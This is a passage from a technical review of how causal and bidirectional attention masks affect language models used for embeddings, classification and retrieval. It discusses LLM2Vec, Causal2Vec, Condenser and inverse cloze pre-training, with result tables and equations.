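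They built encoders and decoders with 0.5 and 1 billion weights from scratch, in Japanese and in English, on 10 or 20 billion tokens depending on size. At each size they added a third model, an existing decoder, Sarashina2.2, already trained on about 10 trillion tokens. Every model then got the same contrastive training, first on about 43 million loosely matched text pairs and then on a smaller, cleaner set. They removed the decoders' causal masks at the start of this stage, and every model averaged its hidden states to make a text vector. The scores are averages over five kinds of embedding task, on a Japanese benchmark and a part of MTEB.

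| Setting | Encoder from scratch | Decoder from scratch | Decoder with 10 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese, 0.5B | 62.1 | 57.1 | 62.8 |
| Japanese, 1B | 63.5 | 61.5 | 66.4 |
| English, 0.5B | 53.7 | 52.1 | 56.5 |
| English, 1B | 54.8 | 52.9 | 57.6 |

Among models trained from scratch, the encoder leads by 1.5 to 4.9 points. Extra pre-training helps more. The third model, pre-trained on 500 to 1,000 times as many tokens, beats the decoder trained from scratch by 4.4 to 5.7 points and overtakes the encoder in all four settings. On Japanese search at 0.5 billion weights, however, the encoder still leads the third model by 61.1 to 55.5.

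These encoders and decoders also differ in layer design, including a local form of attention in most of the encoder's layers, so the mask and objective may not explain the whole gap. Okada and colleagues tried two other decoder designs in English at the smaller size, and both also scored below the encoder, by 1.0 and 1.9 points. The gap narrowed with training, from 2.1 points a quarter of the way through the first pre-training stage to 1.5 at the end. Ettin gives a better indication of what happens later in training, and there the encoder still leads after 2 trillion tokens.

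Before the contrastive stage, Okada and colleagues fine-tuned the models on ordinary tasks, each with its own mask. On Japanese extractive question answering, the 0.5-billion-weight encoder scored 74.6, the decoder trained from scratch scored 55.7, and the decoder with 10 trillion tokens of pre-training scored 73.0. In English, the heavily trained decoder led by only 2.0 points, with a thousand times the pre-training. Under a causal mask, the model has to judge whether a word begins an answer without seeing the words that follow, and extra pre-training has to compensate for that.

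The amount of pre-training doesn't predict the benefit very well either. In English at 0.5 billion weights, the team also adapted InstructLM, pre-trained on about 100 billion tokens, and Qwen2.5, pre-trained on about 18 trillion. Based on the differences they report, these models scored about 57.7 and 57.2, while Sarashina2.2, pre-trained on 10 trillion tokens, scored 56.5. The 180-fold difference in tokens between InstructLM and Qwen2.5 made no visible difference. Perhaps the benefit arrives early, or the kind of text matters more than the amount, as Okada and colleagues suggest.

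The experiment doesn't settle the matter because it didn't include an encoder trained on 10 trillion tokens. Weller and colleagues guess that an encoder with 3 billion weights would beat the decoders with 7 billion or more that lead the embedding leaderboards, but their largest models have 1 billion. The plateau that Park and colleagues found also gives some reason to doubt that an encoder would gain as much from very long training as a decoder does. Large encoders hardly exist, so for now anyone who wants a large embedding model has to start from a decoder.

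### Does attention have to reorganise?

Okada and colleagues also studied how a decoder's attention changes after its causal mask is removed. They tracked the share of attention that goes from each position to later tokens, averaged over all layers. This share is 0 under a causal mask and 0.5 if attention is spread evenly. They also tracked how well the text vectors predicted human similarity ratings on the STS Benchmark.

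In the heavily pre-trained English decoder with 1 billion weights, the correlation with human ratings rose from 0.39 to 0.84 within the first 100 training steps, or about 410,000 text pairs. The share of attention going to later tokens was 0.39 at that point and reached 0.62 only after 3,000 steps, or about 12 million pairs. Most of the improvement in the vectors therefore came long before attention settled.

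Okada and colleagues take this as a sign that removing the mask may not be enough to undo the effects of causal pre-training. Their other measurements make it doubtful that the forward share of attention limits a decoder's performance. The decoder trained from scratch ended with a share of 0.45 and the encoder with 0.44, yet the encoder produced better vectors. Among the smaller English models, InstructLM directed only 0.22 of its attention forwards after the same training and was still one of the best. The share also depends on the sentences used. In the heavily pre-trained 1-billion-weight decoder, it fell from 0.61 to 0.49 when the team measured it on Wikipedia text. Because the share is an average over all layers, it could easily miss a few important layers or attention heads.

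## Changing the attention mask at fine-tuning

Okada and colleagues removed the causal mask from their decoders before the contrastive stage, a common step in building embedding models. Researchers disagree about whether it helps. Dukić describes mask removal as narrowing the gap between pre-training and tasks that label individual words, since those labels often depend on later words. In *Causal2Vec*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) describe it as creating a gap between pre-training and fine-tuning, since the model learned its weights without attending to later words. Both descriptions are accurate, because removing the mask brings a decoder closer to some tasks but takes it further from its own pre-training.

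### What happens to the attention weights

Take "The bank eroded slowly" again, and suppose that one attention head in a decoder produces the scores below.

| Query at | Scores against the four words | Weights with the causal mask | Weights without it | Weight on later words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 2, 1, 1, 0 | 1 | 0.53, 0.20, 0.20, 0.07 | 0.47 |
| bank | 1, 2, 3, 1 | 0.27, 0.73 | 0.08, 0.22, 0.61, 0.08 | 0.69 |
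| eroded | 0, 2, 1, 2 | 0.09, 0.67, 0.24 | 0.05, 0.40, 0.15, 0.40 | 0.40 |
| slowly | 0, 1, 2, 1 | 0.07, 0.20, 0.53, 0.20 | 0.07, 0.20, 0.53, 0.20 | 0 |

A softmax gives some weight to every finite score, so later words receive weight as soon as the minus infinities go. Pre-training never adjusted these scores. If $w_k$ is the weight on word $k$ and $s_j$ the score of word $j$, then

$$\frac{\partial w_k}{\partial s_j} = w_k\,(\mathbb{1}[k=j] - w_j).$$

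Under the causal mask, $w_j$ is exactly zero for every later word, so this derivative is zero for all $k$. The loss was therefore the same whether the score from "bank" to "eroded" was 3 or −3. The score is not random, because the same query and key matrices also produce the scores for pairs that the mask allows, but no training signal corrected it.

Let $\lambda$ be the total weight that now goes to later words, $o$ the old output at a position, and $\bar v$ the weighted average of the later words' values. The new output is

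$$o' = (1-\lambda)\,o + \lambda\,\bar v .$$

At "bank", only 31% of the old output remains, and the other 69% comes from "eroded" and "slowly". This can help or do damage, depending on whether the later layers can use the new material. The last word could already attend to the whole text, so its attention weights in this layer stay the same. Its representation changes only from the next layer on, where it attends to the altered states at other positions. A model that takes its answer from the last position therefore has less to gain from removing the mask than one that needs an answer at every word.

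### Labelling individual words

A causal model can't see later words, so it has to label "Washington" in "Washington resigned" and "Washington flooded" from the same hidden state. *Label Supervised LLaMA Finetuning* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2023) measured how much this hurts labeling. The researchers replaced the next-token head of LLaMA-2-7B, Meta's 7-billion-weight decoder, with a head that scores labels. They then fine-tuned the model with LoRA, which keeps the original weights fixed and trains small matrices added to them.

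With the causal mask, the model reached an F1 of 74.8 on the CoNLL 2003 entity task and 77.4 on OntoNotes, a larger entity dataset. Without the mask, it scored 93.2 and 92.1, slightly above RoBERTa-large's 92.6 and 91.7. CoNLL 2003 has only about 15,000 training sentences, so the model needed fairly little data to learn to use later words.

Dukić and Šnajder (2024), in *Looking Right is Sometimes Right*, tested whether every layer needs its attention mask changed. They divided the 32 layers of two similar decoders, LLaMA-2-7B and Mistral-7B, into four groups of eight and fine-tuned each model with every combination of masked and unmasked groups. The four tasks were entity recognition, chunking (dividing a sentence into short phrases), finding words that signal an event, and finding the aspects of a restaurant that a review mentions and the opinion of each. The scores are test F1, averaged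 over five runs.

| Task | Llama 2: mask kept | Llama 2: removed everywhere | Llama 2: best combination | Mistral: mask kept | Mistral: removed everywhere | Mistral: best combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entities | 74.4 | 90.8 | 92.0 | 75.6 | 92.7 | 92.7 |
| Chunking | 86.4 | 88.0 | 88.5 | 87.2 | 89.2 | 89.2 |
| Event words | 57.4 | 58.4 | 61.6 | 58.4 | 62.6 | 63.9 |
| Restaurant aspects | 48.2 | 40.2 | 54.6 | 55.3 | 64.1 | 65.9 |

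Removing the mask everywhere helps in seven of the eight cases, but LLaMA-2 loses 8 points on restaurant aspects. To explain the differences between tasks, Dukić and Šnajder used a grammatical parser to measure how often the labelled words connect to words on their right. The share of such links is 0.59 for entities, 0.52 for chunking, 0.41 for event words and 0.40 for restaurant aspects.

This is a rare case of a similarity measure that does not depend on transfer scores. It correctly ranks LLaMA-2's gains from full removal (16.4, 1.6, 1.0 and −8.0) but fails for Mistral, whose second-largest gain is on restaurant aspects. That dataset is the smallest, with 2,737 training sentences against about 14,000 for the others. LLaMA-2 may have had too little data there to adapt its attention, and Mistral may have needed less.

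Removing the causal mask from only some layers works because information from later tokens has to reach earlier ones only once. If a middle layer brings "eroded" into the state at "bank", higher layers can process it under a causal mask. LLaMA-2 did best on entities when the lowest and highest eight layers stayed causal, and on restaurant aspects when only the second group of eight layers was unmasked. The "best combination" columns slightly overstate the method's performance because they report the best test score among 16 combinations. But validation and test scores correlated at 0.98 or higher except on event words, so choosing by validation score would usually give a similar result.

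Dukić and Šnajder also pre-trained a four-layer decoder with 68 million weights and found no benefit from removing its mask on any of the four tasks. They conclude that the benefit comes from scale. But scale alone is not enough. Artetxe and colleagues removed the mask from a 6.7-billion-weight decoder, nearly as large as LLaMA-2-7B, and its GLUE score fell by 8 points.

### Classifying a whole text

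GLUE tasks require one answer per input, which a causal model can predict from the last position. In *Adapting Decoder-Based Language Models for Diverse Encoder Downstream Tasks*, Suganthan, Moiseev and colleagues (2025) adapted Google's Gemma 2 decoders into *Gemma Encoder* and fine-tuned it on GLUE with and without the causal mask, using several pooling methods.

| Gemma 2 size | Causal, mean of all positions | Causal, learned pooling | Causal, last position | No causal mask, last position | No causal mask, best pooling |
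|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 84.5 | 86.0 | 88.6 | 89.1 | 89.4 |
| 9 billion | 87.5 | 88.4 | 90.4 | 90.9 | 90.9 |

The benefit of removing the mask depends heavily on the baseline. Removing it adds 4.9 points for the smaller model and 3.4 for the larger when the causal baseline averages its hidden states, but only 0.8 and 0.5 when the baseline uses the last position. Averaging works poorly for causal models because their early hidden states encode only the beginning of the text. On RTE, a small inference task with two labels, the 2-billion-parameter causal model scored 61.0 with averaging and 86.6 with the last position.

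The remaining gain again comes largely from sentence-pair tasks. In the 9-billion-weight model, RTE and the paraphrase task MRPC account for nine tenths of it, and the 2.5-point difference on RTE amounts to only seven of 277 examples. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, mattered more than the mask. Without dropout, the two unmasked models scored 2.2 and 1.3 points lower.

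Even so, Gemma Encoder did not show the 8-point loss that Artetxe and colleagues found. Gemma 2 was pre-trained on trillions of tokens instead of 100 billion, and its layers also differ in design. Nobody has varied these factors one at a time, so the reason for the difference remains unclear.

In the label-supervised LLaMA experiments, removing the mask had mixed effects on whole-text classification.

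| Model | SST-2 (67,300 examples) | AG News (120,000) | Twitter finance (9,938) | SST-5 (8,540) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion, mask kept | 96.7 | 95.4 | 91.9 | 62.3 |
| 7 billion, mask removed | 97.4 | 95.7 | 91.5 | 60.5 |
| 13 billion, mask kept | 96.9 | 95.7 | 91.2 | 62.2 |
| 13 billion, mask removed | 92.8 | 95.4 | 87.9 | 53.0 |

Li, Li and colleagues found that removing the mask from the 7-billion-parameter model helped on the two large datasets and hurt on the two small ones. They suggest that an unmasked model needs more data to correct attention that the mask had blocked during pre-training. Their results on Amazon product reviews, with 200,000 training examples in each of four languages, are consistent with this. Removing the mask helped in all four, by 0.1 to 1.4 points.

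The evidence from the first table is weak, however. None of the four differences for the smaller model is much larger than the sampling error of its test set, and the gain on SST-2 amounts to six reviews. The 13-billion-parameter model's losses are too large to explain by sampling error, and one of them is on SST-2, a large dataset. If the data is needed for repair, the larger model apparently needs more of it.

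The effect of removing the mask also depends on pooling. On SST-5, the unmasked 7-billion-parameter model scored 60.5 when it took the largest value in each dimension and only 46.7 when it used the last position. The causal model scored 62.3 from the last position, so removing the mask without changing the pooling lowered the score by 15.6 points. Gemma Encoder lost nothing from the same change, so the safe choice of pooling also depends on the base model or the training recipe.

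### Training a decoder to attend forwards

If the trouble is attention that pre-training never corrected, a short stage of extra training could correct it before the downstream task begins. BehnamGhader, Adlakha and colleagues (2024), in *LLM2Vec*, turned this idea into a three-step recipe for converting decoders into text encoders:

1. Replace the causal mask with a bidirectional one in every layer.
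2. Train with masked next-token prediction (MNTP) to make the model use later words.
3. Train with SimCSE, a contrastive method that needs no labels. It runs each sentence through the model twice with different random dropout and treats the two resulting vectors as a matching pair.

With $h_{i-1}$ for the hidden state just before the hidden token $x_i$, computed from the partly masked text under the bidirectional mask, the loss in the second step is

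$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{MNTP}} = -\sum_{i \in \mathcal{M}} \log p(x_i \mid h_{i-1}).$$

An MNTP-trained model still predicts each token from the position before it, as a decoder does, so the information about a word sits one position early. To label words with such a model, BehnamGhader and colleagues used features from one token earlier, so that the state at "The" helps label "bank".

The MNTP adaptation runs for only 1,000 steps of 32 passages, which takes 100 minutes on a single graphics processor for a model with 7 billion weights. The team chose Wikipedia text because the models had presumably trained on it already, so any improvement should come from learning to attend forwards rather than from new knowledge.

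The table shows scores on 15 MTEB tasks before any supervised training. Causal models use a weighted average that favours later positions, which worked best for them, and unmasked models use a plain average. S-LLaMA is a version of LLaMA-2 shrunk to 1.3 billion parameters.

| Treatment | S-LLaMA-1.3B | LLaMA-2-7B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal mask kept | 35.0 | 47.9 | 44.0 |
| Mask removed | 30.3 | 38.2 | 50.1 |
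| Mask removed, then MNTP | 42.1 | 48.0 | 53.9 |
| Causal mask kept, then SimCSE | 47.1 | 53.6 | 54.0 |
| Mask removed, then SimCSE | 44.5 | 44.1 | 60.3 |
| Mask removed, then MNTP and SimCSE | 52.4 | 59.0 | 60.5 |

Removing the mask without further training lowers LLaMA-2's score by nearly 10 points. MNTP recovers those points but adds few more. It helps more when contrastive training follows. SimCSE raises the score to 44.1 if it directly follows mask removal and to 59.0 if MNTP comes in between. So 1,000 steps of contrastive training cannot repair the attention by themselves, apparently because a loss on one vector per sentence provides too little information about where each word should attend.

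In the 8-billion-weight Llama 3, removing the mask cut the average score across MTEB from 44.0 to 30.6 and the retrieval score from 15.2 to 3.9. After MNTP, the two scores rose to 48.8 and 24.8.

Word-level tasks show the same pattern. BehnamGhader and colleagues froze each model and trained a linear classifier on its hidden states. On chunking, LLaMA-2 scored 88.2 with the causal mask, 78.2 without it and 91.6 after MNTP. Adding SimCSE lowered the score to 89.7, as one might expect, since it trains whole-sentence vectors.

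LLM2Vec also tests whether MNTP-trained models use later words. The test sentences share a beginning, such as "She loves to travel in summer", but have endings with similar or opposite meanings. The test compares vectors pooled only over the shared beginning. A causal model produces the same vector for that beginning whatever the ending. After mask removal and MNTP, S-LLaMA's vectors for the beginning were clearly closer together when the endings had similar meanings.

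The best share of tokens to mask depended on the use. For Mistral, the team masked 80% for sentence vectors and 20% for word features, because masking 80% degraded the word features. Park and colleagues found a similar trade-off in encoders trained from scratch, where high masking ratios favoured retrieval.

### What remains after supervised training

Most embedding models in use go through supervised contrastive training on pairs of queries and documents, which narrows the gap between MNTP-trained and causal models. In the LLM2Vec experiments, after 1,000 steps of 512 pairs each, MNTP-trained models led causal ones by only 1.1 to 1.6 points on MTEB. They also reached any given score earlier in training, so the conversion is more useful when labelled pairs are scarce.

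Even this lead may come from pooling. The causal baseline still used the weighted average, which was the best choice before supervised training but not necessarily after it. In *Making Text Embedders Few-Shot Learners*, Li, Qin and colleagues (2024) trained Mistral-7B on similar public data and compared pooling methods with and without the causal mask. With the mask, the model scored 64.8 on MTEB using its last position and 61.0 using a plain average. Without the mask, it scored 65.0 and 64.7. The LLM2Vec version of Mistral scored 64.8, the same as the causal model with last-position pooling. The two teams' training recipes differ, so this is not a controlled comparison, but there is little sign of a benefit from removing the mask.

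Li, Qin and colleagues focused mainly on in-context learning, the ability of large decoders to pick up a task from examples in the input. They trained their model with up to five worked examples before each query and argued that a bidirectional mask would interfere with this ability, because the model had acquired it under a causal mask.

| Mistral-7B trained with examples | Tested without examples | Tested with examples | Gain from examples |
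|---|---|---|---|
| Causal mask, last position | 64.7 | 66.1 | 1.4 |
| No causal mask, last position | 65.2 | 65.7 | 0.6 |
| No causal mask, average | 64.9 | 65.2 | 0.3 |

Later work, including *Causal2Vec*, cites this as evidence that removing the mask harms in-context learning. The gain from examples does fall by more than half, but the final scores differ by only 0.3 points. That difference comes almost entirely from the 11 clustering datasets, where the causal model leads by 46.6 to 44.5, which contributes about 0.4 points to the difference in the average over all 56. On search and reranking, the unmasked model is slightly better even with examples. A general loss of in-context learning would probably have shown up in more kinds of task.

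Lin and colleagues compared causal and bidirectional versions of several base models on 30 MTEB datasets, after giving both versions the same supervised training. Removing the causal mask lowered the average score of most models, but Mistral-7B was the exception. They point out that most bidirectional embedding models are built on Mistral-7B, so much of the evidence for removing the mask comes from a single unusual model.

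Causal2Vec instead keeps the causal mask and gives the decoder a summary of the text in advance. A small encoder with 110 million weights turns the whole text into one vector, which goes in front of the text as an extra token. Every word can attend to this token, which gives it some information about the words that follow. The final embedding joins the decoder's states at the summary token and at the end of the text. The method raised the score on the 30 datasets by about 1 point, from 61.8 to 62.8 for S-LLaMA and from 64.8 to 65.9 for Mistral.

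With the summary token in place, removing the mask lowered the score by 0.3 for S-LLaMA and LLaMA-2 and by 0.1 for Mistral. Lin and colleagues take this as further evidence of a mismatch. But these drops are small, about as large as the 0.1 to 0.3 changes from moving the summary token to the other side of the instruction. The test also puts removing the mask at a disadvantage, because the summary already supplies part of what a bidirectional mask would add.

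An embedding taken from the last position is more sensitive to how the text ends than an average over all positions. When Lin and colleagues appended irrelevant text to the inputs, the ordinary causal Mistral lost 6.2 points, while Causal2Vec, which relies less on the end of the text, lost 4.9. A causal model may therefore gain more from a different mask on long documents than these benchmark averages suggest.

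### Base models with some bidirectional training

Of the models compared, only Mistral still works without its causal mask before any further training. To find out why, BehnamGhader and colleagues ran the same Wikipedia paragraph through each model with and without the mask and compared the hidden states. The two sets of states were very different in almost every layer of S-LLaMA and LLaMA-2, but similar in every layer of Mistral and other versions of Mistral-7B.

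They speculate that Mistral's developers used some bidirectional attention in pre-training, for example by letting the model attend freely within the first part of a text. If so, Mistral's pre-training and fine-tuning masks would match after all. Similar states with and without the mask cannot alone confirm this, because a model that gave later words very little weight would also produce them. But removing the mask improved Mistral's text vectors by 6 points, so the model must have drawn something useful from the later words.

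*Diffusion vs. Autoregressive Language Models* (Siyue Zhang and colleagues, 2025) builds an embedding model, DiffEmbed, on Dream-7B, a diffusion language model known to have been pre-trained with a bidirectional mask. Dream-7B learned to restore hidden tokens, as in MLM, but with masking ratios that range up to the entire text, and it generates text by filling in blanks over several rounds. DiffEmbed beat embedding models built on ordinary decoders by 20% on long-document search, 8% on search that requires reasoning and 2% on search that follows detailed instructions, and was about level with them on standard embedding benchmarks.

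These results are consistent with a benefit from matching the masks, and the pattern across tasks is the expected one, since causal models have most trouble with long documents. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the mask, because Dream-7B's developers started from the weights of Qwen2.5, a causal decoder, and trained them on another 580 billion tokens. Compared with an embedding model built directly on Qwen2.5, DiffEmbed therefore benefits from a bidirectional mask, a different objective and extra training on different text. Separating these effects would require continuing Qwen2.5 with CLM on the same 580 billion tokens and then building an embedding model from the result.

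The same history makes DiffEmbed a large version of the LLM2Vec experiment, since both start with a causal decoder and retrain it to fill in hidden words under a bidirectional mask. LLM2Vec uses 32,000 passages, or about 16 million tokens if each passage has 512. Dream-7B used 580 billion tokens, some 36,000 times as many, but that is only about 3% of the roughly 18 trillion tokens used to pre-train Qwen2.5. Ettin's converted decoders remained behind its encoders after a similar proportion of extra training, so Dream-7B may fall short of a model that had the bidirectional mask from the beginning.

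### Encoders used as decoders

The opposite change is adding a causal mask to an encoder. The mask removes the attention weights on later words and increases the rest in proportion, so the model loses information but doesn't rely on any scores that pre-training left uncorrected. Even so, the largest encoder of Artetxe and colleagues lost about as much performance on GLUE from gaining a causal mask as their largest decoder lost from having its mask removed.

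Rothe, Narayan and Severyn (2020), in *Leveraging Pre-trained Checkpoints for Sequence Generation Tasks*, tested this change on text generation. They built encoder-decoder models from existing BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2 weights and trained them to translate, summarise, and split or join sentences. To make BERT generate text, they gave it a causal mask and added randomly initialised attention layers so it could use the input.

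A BERT encoder paired with a GPT-2 decoder often did worse than a model that started entirely from random weights, even though GPT-2's pre-training is closer to the decoder's task, since it learned to predict the next token under a causal mask. Models that used BERT for both the encoder and the decoder did well, and on most tasks sharing one set of weights between the two even helped. RoBERTa paired with GPT-2 also gave strong results. RoBERTa has the same vocabulary as GPT-2 and BERT does not, so the difference in tokenization seems to have hurt performance more than the difference in masks.

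The training sets here had from about 200,000 to several million examples, far more than most GLUE tasks, so the weights from the bidirectional encoder had time to adjust to the causal mask. Rothe and colleagues also found that pre-trained weights mattered most in the encoder, where the mask did not change. Their results show that weights learned with a bidirectional mask can be used in a causal model, but not that they work as well there as weights learned with a causal mask.

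### A causal phase that improves an encoder

In all these cases, the mask changes once and the finished model keeps the new one. Touchent and de la Clergerie changed it twice, switching an encoder to CLM and then back. The matching rule does not predict that this would improve the encoder, because for most of the biomedical training the objective and the mask matched neither the finished model nor the downstream tasks.

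Part of the explanation may be that CLM makes more predictions from the same text. This should help most when a model has much to learn, as the French encoder did. The short return to MLM then seems to have been enough to restore bidirectional attention, much as a brief MNTP stage was enough to create it in LLaMA-2.

Freezing the lowest layers during the causal phase removed the gain, which fits this account. If the low layers mostly learn what individual words and short phrases mean, much of that should be useful under either mask. Dukić and Šnajder provide some support from the other direction. LLaMA-2 did best on entities and chunking with its lowest eight layers still causal, but it did best on event words with those layers unmasked.

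Neither result shows whether the encoder benefits from the causal mask itself or only from the extra predictions. A causal phase could test this with the form of MLM that Artetxe and colleagues used, which moves the hidden tokens to the end of the text. This would keep the causal mask but remove most of the extra predictions.

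## Attention learned in pre-training: the case of single-vector retrieval

The 2019 comparison showed that BERT adapts easily to sentence pairs as a cross-encoder. As a bi-encoder for search, it needs far more data or elaborate training methods, even though it uses the same attention mask and starting weights.

In a cross-encoder, the classification token can collect the result of comparing the two texts in the late layers, as it did in next-sentence prediction. In a bi-encoder, it has a different role, because its vector must encode anything in the text that a future query might be about.

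### How widely a token attends

Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019), in *What Does BERT Look At?*, measured how BERT's tokens spread their attention, using 1,000 passages of Wikipedia with up to 128 tokens each. Their measure was entropy. If an attention head gives token $j$ the weight $\alpha_j$, then

$$H = -\sum_j \alpha_j \log \alpha_j .$$

Suppose a head can attend to four words. If it puts a weight of 0.85 on one word and 0.05 on each of the others, the entropy of the weights is 0.59. If it puts 0.25 on each, the entropy is 1.39. Raising $e$ to these values gives 1.8 and 4, which is roughly the number of words the head uses in each case.

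In BERT's last layer, the classification token's attention had an average entropy of 3.89, equivalent to attending evenly to about 49 tokens. In most earlier layers, its entropy was close to the average for all tokens. Gao and Callan claimed on this basis that BERT is not structurally ready for use in bi-encoders.

### Condenser

Their remedy, Condenser, keeps masked language modelling but changes the route by which information reaches the prediction. It splits BERT's 12 layers into six early and six late layers and adds a two-layer head. With $h_{\mathrm{cls}}$ for the state of the classification token and $h$ for the states of the words,

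$$[h^{\mathrm{early}}_{\mathrm{cls}};\, h^{\mathrm{early}}] = \mathrm{Early}([h^{0}_{\mathrm{cls}};\, h^{0}])$$

$$[h^{\mathrm{late}}_{\mathrm{cls}};\, h^{\mathrm{late}}] = \mathrm{Late}([h^{\mathrm{early}}_{\mathrm{cls}};\, h^{\mathrm{early}}])$$

$$[h^{\mathrm{cd}}_{\mathrm{cls}};\, h^{\mathrm{cd}}] = \mathrm{Head}([h^{\mathrm{late}}_{\mathrm{cls}};\, h^{\mathrm{early}}]).$$

The short circuit is in the third line, where the head receives the classification token's vector from layer 12 but the words' vectors from layer 6. If "eroded" is hidden in "The bank eroded slowly", the head predicts it from these vectors. What the late layers compute about the sentence can improve this prediction only through the classification token's vector, so training pushes them to gather information there. The layer-6 vectors already carry local wording and grammar, so the classification token's vector can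 represent the overall meaning.

Condenser adds up two MLM losses, with $W$ for the output layer that they share and CE for cross-entropy, the negative log probability of the right token:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{i \in \mathcal{M}} \mathrm{CE}(W h^{\mathrm{cd}}_i, x_i) + \sum_{i \in \mathcal{M}} \mathrm{CE}(W h^{\mathrm{late}}_i, x_i).$$

The first loss trains the head's predictions. The second is an ordinary MLM loss on the last of the 12 layers, and it protects BERT's weights from the poor gradients of a randomly initialised head. Gao and Callan trained for about a week on four GPUs, making eight passes over Wikipedia and books, the same sources used to train BERT. They then discarded the head, leaving a model with the same architecture and size as BERT.

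### Imitating the search task

An alternative is to make pre-training resemble search. *Latent Retrieval for Weakly Supervised Open Domain Question Answering* (Lee, Chang and Toutanova, 2019) does this with the inverse cloze task, which removes a sentence from a passage, treats it as a question, and trains a bi-encoder to pick the rest of that passage from thousands of others. The contrastive loss is the same kind used to train search models. In the paper's example, the removed sentence says that "they" are slower than horses but have great stamina, and the model has to find a passage about zebras.

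Lee and colleagues left the sentence in its passage 10% of the time so that the model also learned to match words. When they always removed it, question-answering accuracy on Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries, fell by almost 10 points. When they never removed it, accuracy fell by 6 points, to about the level of BM25, a standard formula for keyword search.

Chang, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Pre-training Tasks for Embedding-based Large-scale Retrieval*, compared inverse cloze pre-training with plain MLM. They fine-tuned each bi-encoder on 1% of Natural Questions and counted how often the annotated passage and answer sentence appeared in the top 100 results. The rate was 79.8% after inverse cloze pre-training, 3.0% after MLM and 0.7% with no pre-training. With 80% of the data, the rates were 93.9%, 71.1% and 38.9%.

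They also tried pairing a sentence with another passage from the same article, and with a passage from a linked article. In a smaller model with 1% of the data, the rates were 77.1% for pairs from the same passage, 73.0% for the same article and 56.9% for a linked article. The pairs worked better the closer together the two texts were, but all three kinds easily beat MLM.

### Condenser against BERT and inverse cloze

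Gao and Callan fine-tuned BERT, an inverse cloze model and Condenser as bi-encoders. In the table, Natural Questions scores are the share of questions with an answer in the top 20 passages. MS MARCO scores are MRR@10 times 100. MRR@10 is the average over queries of one divided by the rank of the first relevant passage, or zero if none is in the top ten.

| Test | Training examples | BERT | Inverse cloze | Condenser |
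|---|---|---|---|---|
| STS Benchmark | 500 | 68.6 | – | 76.6 |
| STS Benchmark | 1,000 | 71.4 | – | 77.8 |
| STS Benchmark | all (about 6,000) | 82.5 | – | 85.6 |
| Natural Questions | 1,000 | 66.6 | 72.9 | 72.7 |
| Natural Questions | 10,000 | 75.9 | 78.4 | 78.3 |
| Natural Questions | all (about 60,000) | 78.4 | 80.9 | 80.1 |
| MS MARCO | 1,000 | 15.6 | 17.5 | 19.2 |
| MS MARCO | 10,000 | 22.8 | 25.1 | 25.8 |
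| MS MARCO | all (about 500,000) | 30.9 | 30.7 | 33.8 |

Condenser's lead over BERT on the STS Benchmark and Natural Questions is largest with few training examples, as structural readiness predicts. With 500 pairs, Condenser also matched the 76.4 scored by a BERT first trained on large sets of human-labelled inference data.

Condenser and inverse cloze perform almost equally well on Natural Questions, even though Condenser's pre-training used neither text pairs nor a contrastive loss. A pre-training objective can therefore differ greatly from search and still prepare a model for it. The comparison is somewhat unfair to inverse cloze, because Gao and Callan could not train a good version on their own hardware. They instead used the published model of Lee and colleagues without its final projection layer, which had produced its vectors during pre-training.

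The results on MS MARCO fit this explanation less well. Inverse cloze loses its advantage once there are 500,000 training queries, as expected if BERT eventually reorganises its attention too. But Condenser keeps a lead of about 3 points at every training set size, so something besides a faster start must be helping it.

BERT nearly matched Condenser on Wikipedia Section Distinction, a task that closely resembles BERT's next-sentence prediction. BERT scored 0.72 and Condenser 0.73 with 1,000 training examples, 0.75 and 0.76 with 10,000, and both scored 0.80 with all 1.8 million. BERT's attention was no better suited to a bi-encoder here than on the STS Benchmark, where it trailed Condenser by 8 points, so a similar pre-training objective can apparently make up for poorly suited attention. The task may also require little information in the vector, since a rough idea of the topic is often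 enough to tell two sections apart.

### Cause or correlate?

Gao and Callan's direct evidence for structural readiness comes from plots of the classification token's attention entropy at each layer, before and after fine-tuning for search. The pattern changed drastically in BERT but little in Condenser and the inverse cloze model. Gao and Callan took this as confirmation that BERT has to reorganise its attention first.

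The plots would look much the same if broad attention were only a by-product of pre-training, because any model that starts closer to a good solution, for whatever reason, should change less during fine-tuning. An experiment that changed only the attention pattern could show whether broad attention itself helps, but Gao and Callan did not run one.

Attention weights also don't reliably show what a model uses. Clark and colleagues found that over half of BERT's attention in layers 6 to 10 goes to the separator token that marks the end of a passage. Changing that attention hardly affected the model's predictions, so they suggested that heads attend to the separator when their function doesn't apply. A rise in a head's attention entropy could therefore mean that the head has started collecting information, or only that it attends less to the separator.

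*Aggretriever* (Lin, Li and Lin, 2022) reports that simple pooling, such as averaging the word states, does not consistently improve search, which suggests that the classification token is not the whole problem. Reusing BERT's MLM head worked better. For each vocabulary entry, the method takes the highest weighted probability that the head gives it at any position. It then compresses these values to 640 numbers and joins them to a shortened classification vector.

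This raised BERT's MS MARCO score from 31.4 to 34.3 with no further pre-training, compared with 33.5 for Condenser with its ordinary vector. The gain was smaller on Natural Questions, where BERT rose from 79.9 to 80.5 and Condenser scored 81.4. So BERT's word states already contain much of the information needed for search, which supports half of Gao and Callan's diagnosis. But fine-tuning can extract that information even when pre-training hasn't prepared the model's attention to do so.

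### The missing control

Condenser differs from BERT in its architecture and also had eight more passes of MLM training. Gao and Callan did not test a BERT with the same extra training but no short circuit. In *Drop your Decoder*, Ma, Lin and colleagues (2024) ran a close equivalent of this test. They continued training BERT either with MLM alone or with an added auto-encoding loss, in which a small decoder reconstructs the text with the help of the classification vector. They class Condenser as an auto-encoding method, although its head uses layer-6 states and their decoder uses masked text.

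The scores are MRR@10 on MS MARCO after full fine-tuning.

| Further pre-training | On Wikipedia and books | On MS MARCO's own text |
|---|---|---|
| None (BERT) | 36.1 | 36.1 |
| MLM only | 37.3 | 39.2 |
| MLM and auto-encoding | 37.7 | 39.3 |
| MLM and bag-of-words prediction | – | 40.1 |

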